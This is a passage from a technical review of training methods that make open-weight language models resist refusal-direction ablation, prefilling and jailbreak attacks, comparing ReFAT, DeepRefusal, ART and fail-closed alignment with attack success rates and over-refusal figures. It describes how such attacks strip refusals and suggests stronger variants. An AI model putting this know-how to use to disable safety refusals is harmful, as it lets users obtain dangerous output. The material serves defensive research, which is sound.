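| Model | Original, ablated | Refusal training, ablated | ReFAT, ablated | ReFAT, no attack |
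|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 5.2% |

In Llama-3-8B, nearly all of the improvement comes from the ablation, because the control, which used extra refusal data alone, lowered ASR by only 2.5 points. In Gemma-7B, refusal data alone accounts for about two thirds of the drop. ReFAT still cut the remaining ASR by more than half, but comparing it only with the original model would have greatly overstated the ablation's contribution.

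The last column gives the rate of harmful answers without an attack. Ablation raises this rate by only 3 points in the trained Llama but more than triples it in Mistral and Gemma, which evidently still partly use the direction.

Two of the printed answers illustrate the change. With its direction ablated, the original Llama greeted a request about identity theft with "A sneaky question!" and then gave instructions. The ReFAT model opened in a similarly chatty tone but then declined, which suggests that ablation could still affect the first few words but no longer determined the rest of the answer. Two examples cannot establish how common this pattern is.

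ReFAT had little effect on general ability, changing scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than one point in all three models. Mistral's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, but plain refusal training produced the same fall, so the ablation does not seem to be the cause. Without an attack, the ReFAT version of Llama gave harmful answers somewhat more often than the version with plain refusal training (7.6% against 4.9%), perhaps because it had seen only about half of its harmful examples with intact activations.

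### DeepRefusal's fixed direction and random ablation

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues choose the direction before training and never update it. Their method, DeepRefusal, selects the direction with a procedure modelled on that of Arditi and colleagues. The selected vector comes from one layer, but DeepRefusal removes it throughout the network.

The ablation is random by layer and by token. For each layer $l$, the trainer draws a variable $Q_l$ that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. For each token position $t$ at that layer, it draws another such variable, $M_{l,t}$. The activation becomes

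$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\big(\hat r^\top h_t^{(l)}\big)\,\hat r$$

The trainer removes the component only if both draws are 1, which happens with probability $p \times p$, or 25% at the recommended $p = 0.5$. In Llama-3-8B, a text of 100 tokens has $32 \times 100 = 3{,}200$ combinations of layer and position. On average, the trainer selects 16 layers and 50 positions in each, so it ablates the direction at 800 of these combinations. Each token then loses its component at about eight of the 32 layers, and the layers in between can restore it. An attacker who ablates the direction at every layer removes it again each time, so the training adversary is weaker than the attack the model must withstand.

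The published algorithm ablates the refusal direction from the residual stream and from the outputs of the attention block and the multi-layer perceptron, apparently with a separate random draw for each. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of the three is ablated at a given layer and token is $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$.

These sites include the answer's tokens, so the model has to keep refusing even when the direction is removed mid-sentence. In ReFAT's notation, $H(x)$ covers only the last token of the user's message, so its formulas leave out the answer's tokens.

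DeepRefusal also trains against prefilling, with a technique from Qi and colleagues (2025). For some harmful requests, the trainer inserts the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then requires a refusal. Prefixes of this length force the model to start refusing later than it normally would, because refusals usually began within the first 20 tokens of an answer in earlier work cited by Xie and colleagues.

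The full objective combines these prefixed examples with ordinary ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x_{\text{harm}},\, y_{\text{harm},\le k};\, h')\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x;\, h')\big]$$

where $k$ is the length of the prefix and $\alpha = 0.2$. The ablated activations $h'$ appear in both terms. Harmless requests thus undergo ablation too, whereas ReFAT leaves them alone. Xie and colleagues used 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 borderline ones, and one pass over the data took about 45 minutes on a single A100 GPU.

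### Which parts of DeepRefusal matter

Xie and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on Llama-3-8B. The ablation attack in these tests uses a direction computed on the trained model.

| Training | ASR under ablation | ASR under prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Plain refusal training | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Prefixes only ($p = 0$) | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Ablation only | 0.0% | 83.7% |
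| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepRefusal, separate direction per layer | 77.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepRefusal, direction recomputed | 75.8% | 76.2% |

Each ingredient protected the model only against the attack it imitates. Training with ablation but no prefixes reduced the attack success rate under ablation to zero, but prefilling still worked as well as it did on a model with plain refusal training. Training with prefixes alone protected against prefilling but not ablation. Although both attacks suppress refusal, learning to refuse without the main refusal direction did not enable this model to recover from a few prefilled compliant words. This counts against the hope that attacking a known mechanism during training yields general robustness, even when the training fully protects against that attack.

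Varying $p$ with the prefixes in place gave the following results:

| $p$ | Sites ablated ($p^2$) | ASR under ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The protection appears abruptly. Ablating 9% of sites during training hardly helps, while ablating 25% nearly eliminates the vulnerability. A plausible reason is that sparse ablation leaves enough of the original direction for the model to refuse in the usual way, so training puts little pressure on it to develop an alternative. Xie and colleagues did not test fractions between 9% and 25%, and the threshold could differ in another model.

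Xie and colleagues report an ASR of 0.2% for the recommended setting in three tables and 3.3% in another, without explaining the discrepancy. It could come from separate training runs or newly sampled answers. The gap is small compared with the drop from 73.5%, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points elsewhere in the paper.

The over-refusal figures come from 200 harmless prompts that sound risky. The rise from 20.0% to 28.5% is 17 more refusals, and at $p = 1$ the model refuses about half of the prompts. Plain refusal training, the control, scored 39.5%, so DeepRefusal at $p = 0.5$ over-refuses less than the control. Xie and colleagues give no figure for the original Llama, so their results don't show how much over-refusal the whole procedure adds.

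Training with the direction removed also reduced Llama's conversation quality, lowering its MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94. Plain refusal training on the same data lowered it to 6.27. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, a slightly smaller drop than under plain refusal training.

All of these design tests used one model. Llama-2-7B trained with the same recipe still had an ASR of 36.9% under ablation, so the near-zero result for Llama-3-8B does not hold for every model.

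### ART's simulated weight edit

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) designed ART for models whose weights anyone can download. Developers can use it alone or on top of defences against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues combined it with two such defences: TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

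ART simulates abliteration in an inner loop and measures which edit does the most harm:

1. The trainer computes a difference in means for every layer.
2. For each layer in turn, it makes a copy of the model in which that layer can no longer write along its own direction.
3. It measures each copy's cross-entropy on harmful text, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, and keeps the copy with the lowest value. In this copy, harmful answers have become most likely.
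4. It computes the gradient that would make harmful text less likely in the edited copy, and applies this gradient to the original weights.
5. In the same update, it trains the original model on acceptable text to preserve its abilities.

With $\theta$ for the original weights and $\tilde\theta$ for the edited ones, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log\big(\mathrm{CE}_{\tilde\theta}(y_{\text{harm}}) + \varepsilon\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathrm{CE}_{\theta}(y_{\text{safe}})$$

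where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Kuo and colleagues weight the losses 1 and 2. Because of the logarithm, the gradient of the attack loss is approximately $-\nabla \mathrm{CE} / \mathrm{CE}$. At a cross-entropy of 1, the update pushes with full strength; at 4, when harmful text is already unlikely, it pushes with a quarter of that. This should restrain the training from making harmful text ever more improbable at the expense of everything else.

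ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse after ablation. ART instead lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Kuo and colleagues left out alignment data, which TAR and SEAM use, because they found that it made the model refuse more harmless requests.

In the min-max formulation, ART's adversary chooses from one candidate edit per layer. It searches more than ReFAT's adversary, which uses whatever directions the averages produce, and far less than LAT's, which can move activations anywhere within a size limit. It also ranks the candidates by their effect on harmful text, which ReFAT does not do. To save compute, Kuo and colleagues update the choice of layer only every ten steps in a 200-step run. Their algorithm computes the means from the current batch of four examples, so the directions are probably noisy.

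On Gemma3-1B, ART lowered the attack success rate (ASR) under abliteration from 93% to 49%. It lowered ASR from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. The test was demanding, counting a request as answered if any combination of edited layer and edit strength produced a harmful answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 training steps and a different judge, ASR fell from 99% to 65%. A fine-tuning attack on that model worked about as well after ART (76.8%) as before (76.6%).

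ART also lowered Gemma's ASR under prefilling from 20% to 5%, without any prefixes in training. DeepRefusal's variant without prefixes gained no such protection. The difference may come from ART's objective, since a model that assigns harmful text a low probability is less likely to produce it after a compliant opening. But Gemma was only weakly vulnerable to this prefilling attack before ART. Kuo and colleagues also report no control that uses the same loss without the simulated edit, so it is unclear how much of the improvement under either prefilling or abliteration depends on removing the refusal direction during training.

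But ART also raised the share of ordinary Alpaca instructions that Gemma refused from 0% to 11%. These are everyday requests, unlike the deliberately borderline prompts in XSTest, so a rate of 11% would be a serious nuisance to users. With TAR alone, the refusal rate on these instructions was 13.5%, and adding ART lowered it to 5%.

### Fixed or recomputed directions

Yu and colleagues recompute the direction to keep up with the changing weights. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing it and found the result "very unstable". The new directions often failed to suppress refusal when ablated or to induce it when added. The two methods differ in several other ways that could affect the outcome.

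| | ReFAT | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, every 4 steps | Selected once before training |
| Test of its effect on refusal | None | Ablation and addition |
| Vectors removed | A separate one for each layer | The same one at all layers |
| Extent of ablation | All chosen layers, in half of the harmful batches | 25% of sites, in every batch |
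| Harmless requests | Intact | Ablated |
| Llama-3-8B, original model under ablation | 53.3% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained model under ablation | 10.4% | 0.2% |

Xie and colleagues' experiment does not isolate the effect of recomputing. Their variant with a fixed, separate direction for each layer did about as badly (77.4%) as the recomputed one (75.8%), and neither did noticeably better than training without ablation (77.7%). They modelled the recomputed variant on ReFAT, which uses a separate direction for each layer. If their variant does too, the separate directions alone could explain its failure.

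Training with separate directions removed might fail because most of them do not control refusal. When such a direction is removed, the model can still refuse in its usual way without learning anything new. DeepRefusal's selected direction passed a causal test, so removing it is more likely to stop the model from refusing, which is the problem that training is supposed to solve.

The recomputed variant also had an anomalously high ASR under prefilling, 76.2%, although training with prefixes alone reduced it to 3.0%. Either the variant lacked the prefixes or its training went wrong in some broader way. A broader failure could also explain the poor result under ablation, but missing prefixes alone could not, because training with the fixed direction reached 0.0% without them.

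The two groups also tested against different attacks. Yu and colleagues ablated each layer's own difference in means, which is the kind of perturbation ReFAT trains on. Xie and colleagues ablated a single selected direction everywhere, as DeepRefusal does in training. The second attack looks considerably stronger, with an ASR of 92.5% on the original Llama-3-8B compared with 53.3% for the first, though the requests and judges also differed. Each method may have done well partly because its test resembled its training. Researchers could separate the effect of the training method from that of the test by training models with each combination of fixed or recomputed and shared or separate directions, then running both attacks on every model.

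Sampling noise could also make a recomputed direction unstable. Let $D$ be the distance between the true harmful and harmless means, $V$ the variance of the activations within each group, summed over all coordinates, and $n$ the number of prompts of each kind. Each estimate equals the true difference plus an error of squared length about $2V/n$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors of two independent estimates are usually close to orthogonal, so the cosine similarity between the estimates is roughly

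$$\cos \approx \frac{D^2}{D^2 + 2V/n}$$

Suppose $V = 10D^2$. With 128 prompts of each kind, two estimates have a cosine similarity of about 0.86. This falls to 0.62 with ReFAT's 32 prompts, and to 0.17 with the four examples in one of ART's batches. The adversary would then use fairly different directions from one estimate to the next, even if the model did not change. This noise could weaken training, because the adversary often misses the direction that matters, or improve it, because the model is exposed to a wider range of perturbations than a fixed vector provides.

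Training may also move the refusal direction. If the direction reflects how the refusals in the training data begin, as Labunets argues, fine-tuning on new refusals should shift it to reflect how those begin. This supports Yu and colleagues' case for recomputing the direction and is consistent with the instability that Xie and colleagues saw.

Recomputing has another weakness, even with perfect estimates. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, objects that earlier methods suppress only one direction at a time, which leaves the model free to use refusal mechanisms it learned before. Suppose a model refuses through direction $a$. When the trainer removes $a$, the model learns to refuse through $b$. The trainer then estimates and removes $b$, but $a$ is now intact again, so the model can return to it. The model never has to refuse with both directions removed. A fixed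 adversary leaves a related gap because it always removes $a$ and never $b$. To close both gaps, a trainer would have to keep the old directions ablated while removing each new one.

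## Removing several refusal directions in turn

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ablate every refusal direction found so far while the model learns to refuse again, to stop it from falling back on an earlier one.

A refusal mechanism is fail-open if losing one part of it makes the model comply, and fail-closed if the model still refuses. By this definition, ordinary chat models are fail-open. Ablating one difference-in-means direction in each of four such models raised the attack success rate to between 60% and 92%, even though these models can have several refusal directions.

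### The steps of a training round

Fail-closed alignment fine-tunes a model for ten rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The trainer searches the current model for a direction that controls refusal, using RDO, the gradient-based method of Wollschläger and colleagues. The search starts from a difference in means and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.
2. The trainer adds this direction to the list and builds an operator that deletes the span of the whole list, meaning every combination of the directions found so far.
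3. It trains the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while the operator acts at every layer and token position.
4. In the same updates, it trains the model on 4,700 harmless prompts without any ablation, so that its predictions stay close to those of the original model.

With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $A_k$ for the operator in round $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x_{\text{harm}};\, A_k)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{safe}})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{safe}})\big)\big]$$

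The KL term sums the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities over the answer, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each round produces a checkpoint, and Coalson and Hong keep the one with the lowest ASR on 50 separate harmful prompts, tested with and without jailbreaks. The final model may therefore come from a round before the tenth.

Repeatedly finding a direction and projecting it out predates fail-closed alignment. Brugere and colleagues describe INLP, a 2020 method that trains a series of linear classifiers for an attribute and, after training each one, removes from the activations the information it uses. INLP aims to erase the attribute, whereas fail-closed alignment retrains the model after each removal so that it learns to refuse using other directions.

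### Projecting out two overlapping directions

Suppose the trainer has found the directions $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The operator is

$$A_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ form an orthonormal basis for the span of these directions. They have length 1, stand at right angles to one another and span the same space as the original directions. A standard procedure, the QR decomposition, computes them.

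The basis is necessary because refusal directions are usually not orthogonal. Take the unit vectors $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activation $h = (3, 4, 5)$. The components of $h$ are 3 along $r_1$ and $0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot 4 = 5$ along $r_2$.

Subtracting both components from $h$ gives $(3, 4, 5) - (3, 0, 0) - (3, 4, 0) = (-3, 0, 5)$. This overshoots because the two directions share a part that the trainer subtracts twice. Ablating the directions one after the other does not work either. Removing $r_1$ gives $(0, 4, 5)$, whose component along $r_2$ is 3.2. Removing that component gives $(-1.92, 1.44, 5)$, which again has a component along $r_1$.

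The first basis vector is $q_1 = r_1$. Subtracting from $r_2$ its component along $q_1$ leaves $(0, 0.8, 0)$, and rescaling this gives $q_2 = (0, 1, 0)$. The components of $h$ along $q_1$ and $q_2$ are 3 and 4, and removing both gives $(0, 0, 5)$.

| Operation | Result | Left along $r_1$ | Left along $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract both components of $h$ | $(-3, 0, 5)$ | −3 | −1.8 |
| Ablate $r_1$, then $r_2$ | $(-1.92, 1.44, 5)$ | −1.92 | 0 |
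| Project with $q_1$ and $q_2$ | $(0, 0, 5)$ | 0 | 0 |

The size of the leftovers depends on the original activation, so a model could learn to recognise harmful prompts from them instead of developing a new way of refusing.

Coalson and Hong require each new direction to be linearly independent of the earlier ones, but the threshold is very low. A candidate of length 1 passes if the part of it outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001. For example, after $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, the nearly identical vector $(1, 0.0001, 0)$ would pass, and the operator would then delete the whole second coordinate. Ten rounds therefore remove ten dimensions, but not necessarily ten different refusal mechanisms.

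### Ablating all ten directions

Coalson and Hong examined the directions in Llama-3-8B, the model for which they reported the lowest jailbreak attack success rate. For comparison, they trained a variant in which each round ablated only the latest direction.

The first experiment added each direction separately to the activations on 200 harmless prompts. Five of the ten directions lowered the compliance rate below 80%, three of them below 10%. In the variant, five directions also lowered compliance below 80%, but only one lowered it below 10%. Both forms of training therefore yield several directions that can induce refusal.

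When the researchers cumulatively ablated all ten directions, ASR on 200 harmful prompts rose from 0% to 1% in the fail-closed model and from 0% to 97% in the variant. The variant had several refusal directions but no way to refuse without them. This is good evidence that removing directions one at a time can shift refusal to other directions without making it redundant.

The 1% is weaker evidence of security. If the tested model comes from the tenth round, the trainer had taught it to refuse with exactly these ten directions removed, so the test repeats the training condition on new prompts. The variant never faced that condition, because its tenth round removed only the tenth direction. Redundancy among the ten directions also cannot explain the result, since all ten are removed. The model must be refusing through something that the ten searches did not find.

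Coalson and Hong also measured each direction's cosine similarity with the model's activations, averaged over all layers. On harmful prompts, the first five directions had similarities of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The GCG jailbreak reduced all five by 10–15%, while the AutoDAN and PAIR jailbreaks reduced the first two by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%. In undefended models, jailbreaks had reduced the similarity with the single refusal direction by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong conclude that no attack suppresses all the directions at once. The measurements support this in that each direction stays partly active, but they do not show how much activation the model needs to refuse.

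### Why the later directions barely activate

Directions six to ten had similarities of about zero on all prompts. Coalson and Hong conjecture that the later rounds push the model to encode refusal in other ways, such as nonlinear operations, which a search for single directions cannot capture. They leave this for future work.

A less interesting explanation is that the later directions lie mostly within the span that the trainer already removes. Each search starts from a difference in means on the current model with nothing ablated. The first five directions are still active in that model, so the starting point probably lies largely within their span. A candidate can stay close to that span and still pass the independence test. The similarities are computed only from the part of each direction outside the earlier span, and if that part is mostly an accident of the optimisation, no prompt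 would activate it much. Reporting how much of each direction lies outside the earlier span would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The later directions may still be partly active. In a separate analysis of the final Llama-3-8B model, eight of the ten directions were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The same was true of eight directions in Gemma-2-2B and seven in Gemma-2-9B. At least three of Llama's last five directions therefore seem to respond to harmfulness, but a statistically significant difference can still be too small to affect refusal.

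### Ablating newly estimated directions

An attacker would not be limited to the directions on the trainer's list. In an appendix, Coalson and Hong report tests with one difference-in-means direction and one direction found by RDO, each ablated separately:

| Model | Original, difference in means | Original, RDO | Fail-closed, difference in means | Fail-closed, RDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
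| Llama-3-8B | 92.0% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.0% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They imply, but do not state, that they estimated the directions afresh on each trained model. Reusing directions from the original models would make the test much easier to pass, because training had already removed similar ones.

If the directions are fresh, these are strong results for three of the models. But in Llama-3-8B, one vector found by RDO raised ASR to 17%, while the ten directions from training together raised it to only 1%. Some of the model's refusals evidently still depend on a direction the trainer's list does not cover. An attacker could also copy the defender's procedure, removing each new direction and searching for another. Coalson and Hong did not test this attack, since they ablated only one new direction at a time.

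They also attacked neurons instead of directions, ranking them by importance on harmful and harmless prompts and switching off those that mattered only for the harmful ones. Three of the four original models reached an ASR of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. No fail-closed model passed 85% until it had lost about 19%. The training had not targeted neurons, so this suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the rest of the model. But the comparison includes no other defence, and ordinary refusal training might have had some of the same effect.

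Fail-closed alignment lowered the average ASR of prefilling attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the ASR for Llama-3-8B was still 83.5–87.5%. Llama-3-8B usually complied when its response began with a few words of a harmful answer, even though it refused almost everything with ten directions removed. The result for DeepRefusal without its prefixes was similar. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may need explicit training against prefilling.

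### Rounds, utility weight and training answers

Coalson and Hong tested the method's settings on Gemma-2-2B by measuring the average attack success rate across GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a set of human-written jailbreaks.

ASR fell from 54.8% before training to 1.2% after seven rounds, with most of the improvement coming by the fourth or fifth round. General accuracy and compliance with harmless requests changed little. Later rounds may have added little because their searches no longer found a direction that the model needs for refusal.

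The utility weight $\lambda$ affected over-refusal more than safety. At $\lambda = 0$, ASR was 0.1%, but the model complied with just 40.8% of harmless requests. At $\lambda = 2$, it complied with 94.5%, and ASR was 1.8%. Most of the change occurred below $\lambda = 1$, the value that Coalson and Hong chose.

The source of the training answers also mattered. Coalson and Hong had each original model write its own refusals and helpful answers, then filtered out those of the wrong kind. Compared with a fixed set of refusals written by Llama-3-8B and standard Alpaca answers, a model's own answers gave 46.8% lower ASR, apparently in relative terms, and 5.6% higher compliance. ASR was low with either set, so the gain in safety is only one or two percentage points. Coalson and Hong suspect that answers from other sources teach the model a different style as well as refusal. Llama-2-7B already refused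 many harmless requests, so for that model they instead used Llama-3-8B's answers to the XSTest prompts.

Ablating only the latest direction gave about five times the attack success rate (ASR) of the full method, which implies roughly 6–8%. Most of the drop from 54.8% therefore does not require cumulative ablation, at least against these jailbreak prompts. Cumulative ablation helped much more when Coalson and Hong attacked the directions themselves. The ASR for Llama-3-8B was then 1% with it and 97% without it.

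Replacing RDO with the difference in means gave an even lower ASR of 0.9%, but reduced general accuracy by 5.1%. Coalson and Hong suggest that difference-in-means directions overlap with harmless concepts, which the ablation disrupts.

The method needs about two forward and two backward passes per update, and projecting out ten directions takes hardly longer than projecting out one. Training on a quarter of the data raised the average attack success rate over six jailbreaks only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

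### Prefix training and over-refusal

Changing the training answers might be a simpler way to spread refusal than Coalson and Hong's method, which uses an adversary inside the model. Their comparison includes one such approach, proposed by Qi and colleagues, which trains the model on harmful prefixes followed by refusals. With no ablation during training, it reduced Llama-3-8B's ASR to 2.0% under difference-in-means ablation and 16.0% under RDO, about the same as fail-closed alignment. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, however, training on prefixes alone left the same model with an ASR of 77.7% under ablation. The two groups used different training data and settings, and neither paper explains the gap.

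The protection in Coalson and Hong's tests came with heavy over-refusal. The table compares compliance on 50 harmless XSTest prompts with ASR under difference-in-means ablation:

| Model | Prefix training, XSTest compliance | Prefix training, ASR | Fail-closed, XSTest compliance | Fail-closed, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30% | 1.0% | 46% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26% | 2.0% | 92% | 0.0% |
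| Gemma-2-2B | 40% | 1.5% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 42.5% | 76% | 0.0% |

Prefix training protected only three models, the same three that it made refuse most of the borderline harmless prompts. A model that readily refuses anything suspicious may produce few harmful answers under ablation even if training has not made its recognition of harm more redundant. Fail-closed alignment gave similar or better protection with less over-refusal in those three models, which is the best argument here for using an adversary.

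Refusal in Gemma-2-9B still depended on one direction after prefix training. Coalson and Hong attacked this model with FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of a request and asks the model to restore it. The attack succeeded on 82% of requests and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activation lowered the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself to stop the attack.

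### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models to give longer refusals. They reasoned that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal that an attacker can easily find and delete. They used GPT-4o to write refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal consisted of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a brief ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three models on these examples mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions, a procedure they call extended-refusal fine-tuning.

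They then computed candidate refusal directions on each fine-tuned model, removed them from the weights one at a time, and reported the edit that reduced refusals most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent. The refusal rates below come from 550 harmful questions:

| Model | Original, abliterated | Extended refusal, intact | Extended refusal, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
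| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

A second automated judge gave similar figures of 89.3–94.6%. Fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliterating the fine-tuned models had a larger effect on two of them, lowering Llama-2-7B's score from 46.4% to 41.8% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 59.6% to 54.4%. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become intertwined with general abilities.

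But longer refusals may delay the decision to refuse instead of spreading it over more directions. The attack estimates a refusal direction from activations on the prompt, just before a fine-tuned model begins a neutral overview. The model explicitly refuses several sentences later, and the activations there might contain a single direction that this attack misses. Brugere and colleagues similarly object that the method disperses refusal across token positions but its evaluation uses the same attack statistic. An attacker could instead collect activations where the overview ends and the refusal begins.

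The experiment also lacks a control trained on short refusals to the same prompts, so extra refusal data alone may explain part of the gain, as in Yu and colleagues' tests. Abu Shairah and colleagues also did not measure refusals of borderline harmless requests. Prefix training looked worse when those refusals were counted than it did on ASR alone.

### Repetitive openings and stable rank

Extended refusals also begin differently from one another, because each overview starts with its own topic. If repeated openings concentrate refusal in one direction, as Labunets proposes, these varied openings alone could make refusal harder to ablate.

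Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix $M$, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest one squared:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

If every row of $M$ lies along one line, the stable rank is 1. It rises as the rows spread more evenly over several directions. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, the formula reduces to

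$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{1}{\max_t f_t}$$

where $f_t$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $t$. Suppose 20 of 40 refusals begin with "I", 10 with "Sorry" and 10 with "No". The most common opening has a share of one half, so the stable rank is 2, although there are three different openings. Four openings used equally often would give a stable rank of 4. Adding rare alternatives to a dominant opening therefore helps very little.

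The activations need not share this structure, since the model's predictions and many layers lie between them and the tokens. Labunets tested this by taking small training steps on OLMo-2 1B and recording how each step moved the activations. Steps towards a refusal's first token moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards random English words or compliant answers moved them the other way. The movements had a similar stable rank to the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts, around 1 to 3 out of a maximum of 60 on sets of 60 prompts.

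Labunets then trained new refusals into the same model. The training data paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals split equally among 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. To compare models that refused about equally often, Labunets tested each at the first checkpoint with a refusal rate of at least 60%. With more openings, the activation differences had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals. Over the course of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

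Even with 16 openings, removing one vector could still eliminate many refusals, and Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence. The attack was helped by estimating the direction from the same prompts it was tested on, but limited by removing only one vector. If varied openings only spread refusal over a few more directions, an attacker could remove those too. Labunets did not test such an attack.

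Varying how refusals open might also improve cumulative ablation. Coalson and Hong train each model on its own refusals, which may open in much the same way, as Abu Shairah and colleagues found with Llama-2-7B's refusals. On Labunets's account, each round could then create another concentrated refusal direction for the next round to find and remove. Repeating the ten rounds with varied openings would show whether fewer rounds are enough, and whether RDO still finds a vector that raises Llama-3-8B's ASR to 17%.

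## Steering towards harmful concepts during training

The methods described so far delete a direction that the model uses to refuse. A trainer can also add a direction, such as one that makes answers malicious, and the effect depends on the answers in the training data. An adversary adds a harmful direction while the model trains on safe answers, so the model learns to answer safely despite it. Preventative steering adds a direction for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it that trait, so the weights don't need to learn it. Concept ablation uses the same kind of data but deletes the unwanted concept from the activations, so the model can't use it to fit the answers.

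### What the gradient rewards

Let $v$ be a vector for the unwanted concept, $\hat v$ the same vector scaled to length 1, and $y_{\text{data}}$ the answer in the fine-tuning data.

| Method | Loss | What should remain without the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial steering | $-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x;\, h + \alpha v)$ | Refusal that withstands similar pushes |
| Preventative steering | $-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{data}} \mid x;\, h + \alpha v)$ | The task in the data, without the trait |
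| Concept ablation | $-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{data}} \mid x;\, h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v)$ | The task, learned through other concepts |

A one-dimensional example shows how the gradients differ. Suppose the weights supply an amount $m$ of the concept, starting at 0. The bad answers in the data are most likely when the total amount of the concept is 3, and safe answers are most likely when it is 0. The loss on an answer is half the squared distance between the total and the value at which that answer is most likely.

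| Training | Loss | Gradient at $m = 0$ | Final $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad answers | $\tfrac12(m - 3)^2$ | −3 | 3 |
| Preventative steering, push of 3 | $\tfrac12(m + 3 - 3)^2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Preventative steering, push of 5 | $\tfrac12(m + 5 - 3)^2$ | 2 | −2 |
| Concept ablation | $\tfrac12(0 - 3)^2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial steering, push of 3, safe answers | $\tfrac12(m + 3 - 0)^2$ | 3 | −3 |

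When training ends, the trainer removes the intervention and only $m$ remains. Two published explanations of preventative steering correspond to different rows, and both can be right, depending on the strength of the push. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the added vector means the model doesn't need to shift towards the trait, as happens with a push of 3. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write that the vector forces the weights to move away from the trait to compensate, as happens with a push of 5.

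Concept ablation also leaves $m$ at 0, but for a different reason. The projection removes the part of the gradient along $\hat v$, so training gives the weights no direct push to produce more of the concept. The loss stays at 4.5 until the model fits the data another way. The component along $\hat v$ can still drift as a side effect of other updates, because nothing constrains it.

The last row shows the risk that a model will cancel a fixed steering vector by subtracting a constant, without getting better at recognising harmful requests. The constant remains after training and could make the model refuse harmless prompts. Training on harmless prompts without steering should discourage this, and so should varying the steering vector, since one constant cannot cancel many different vectors.

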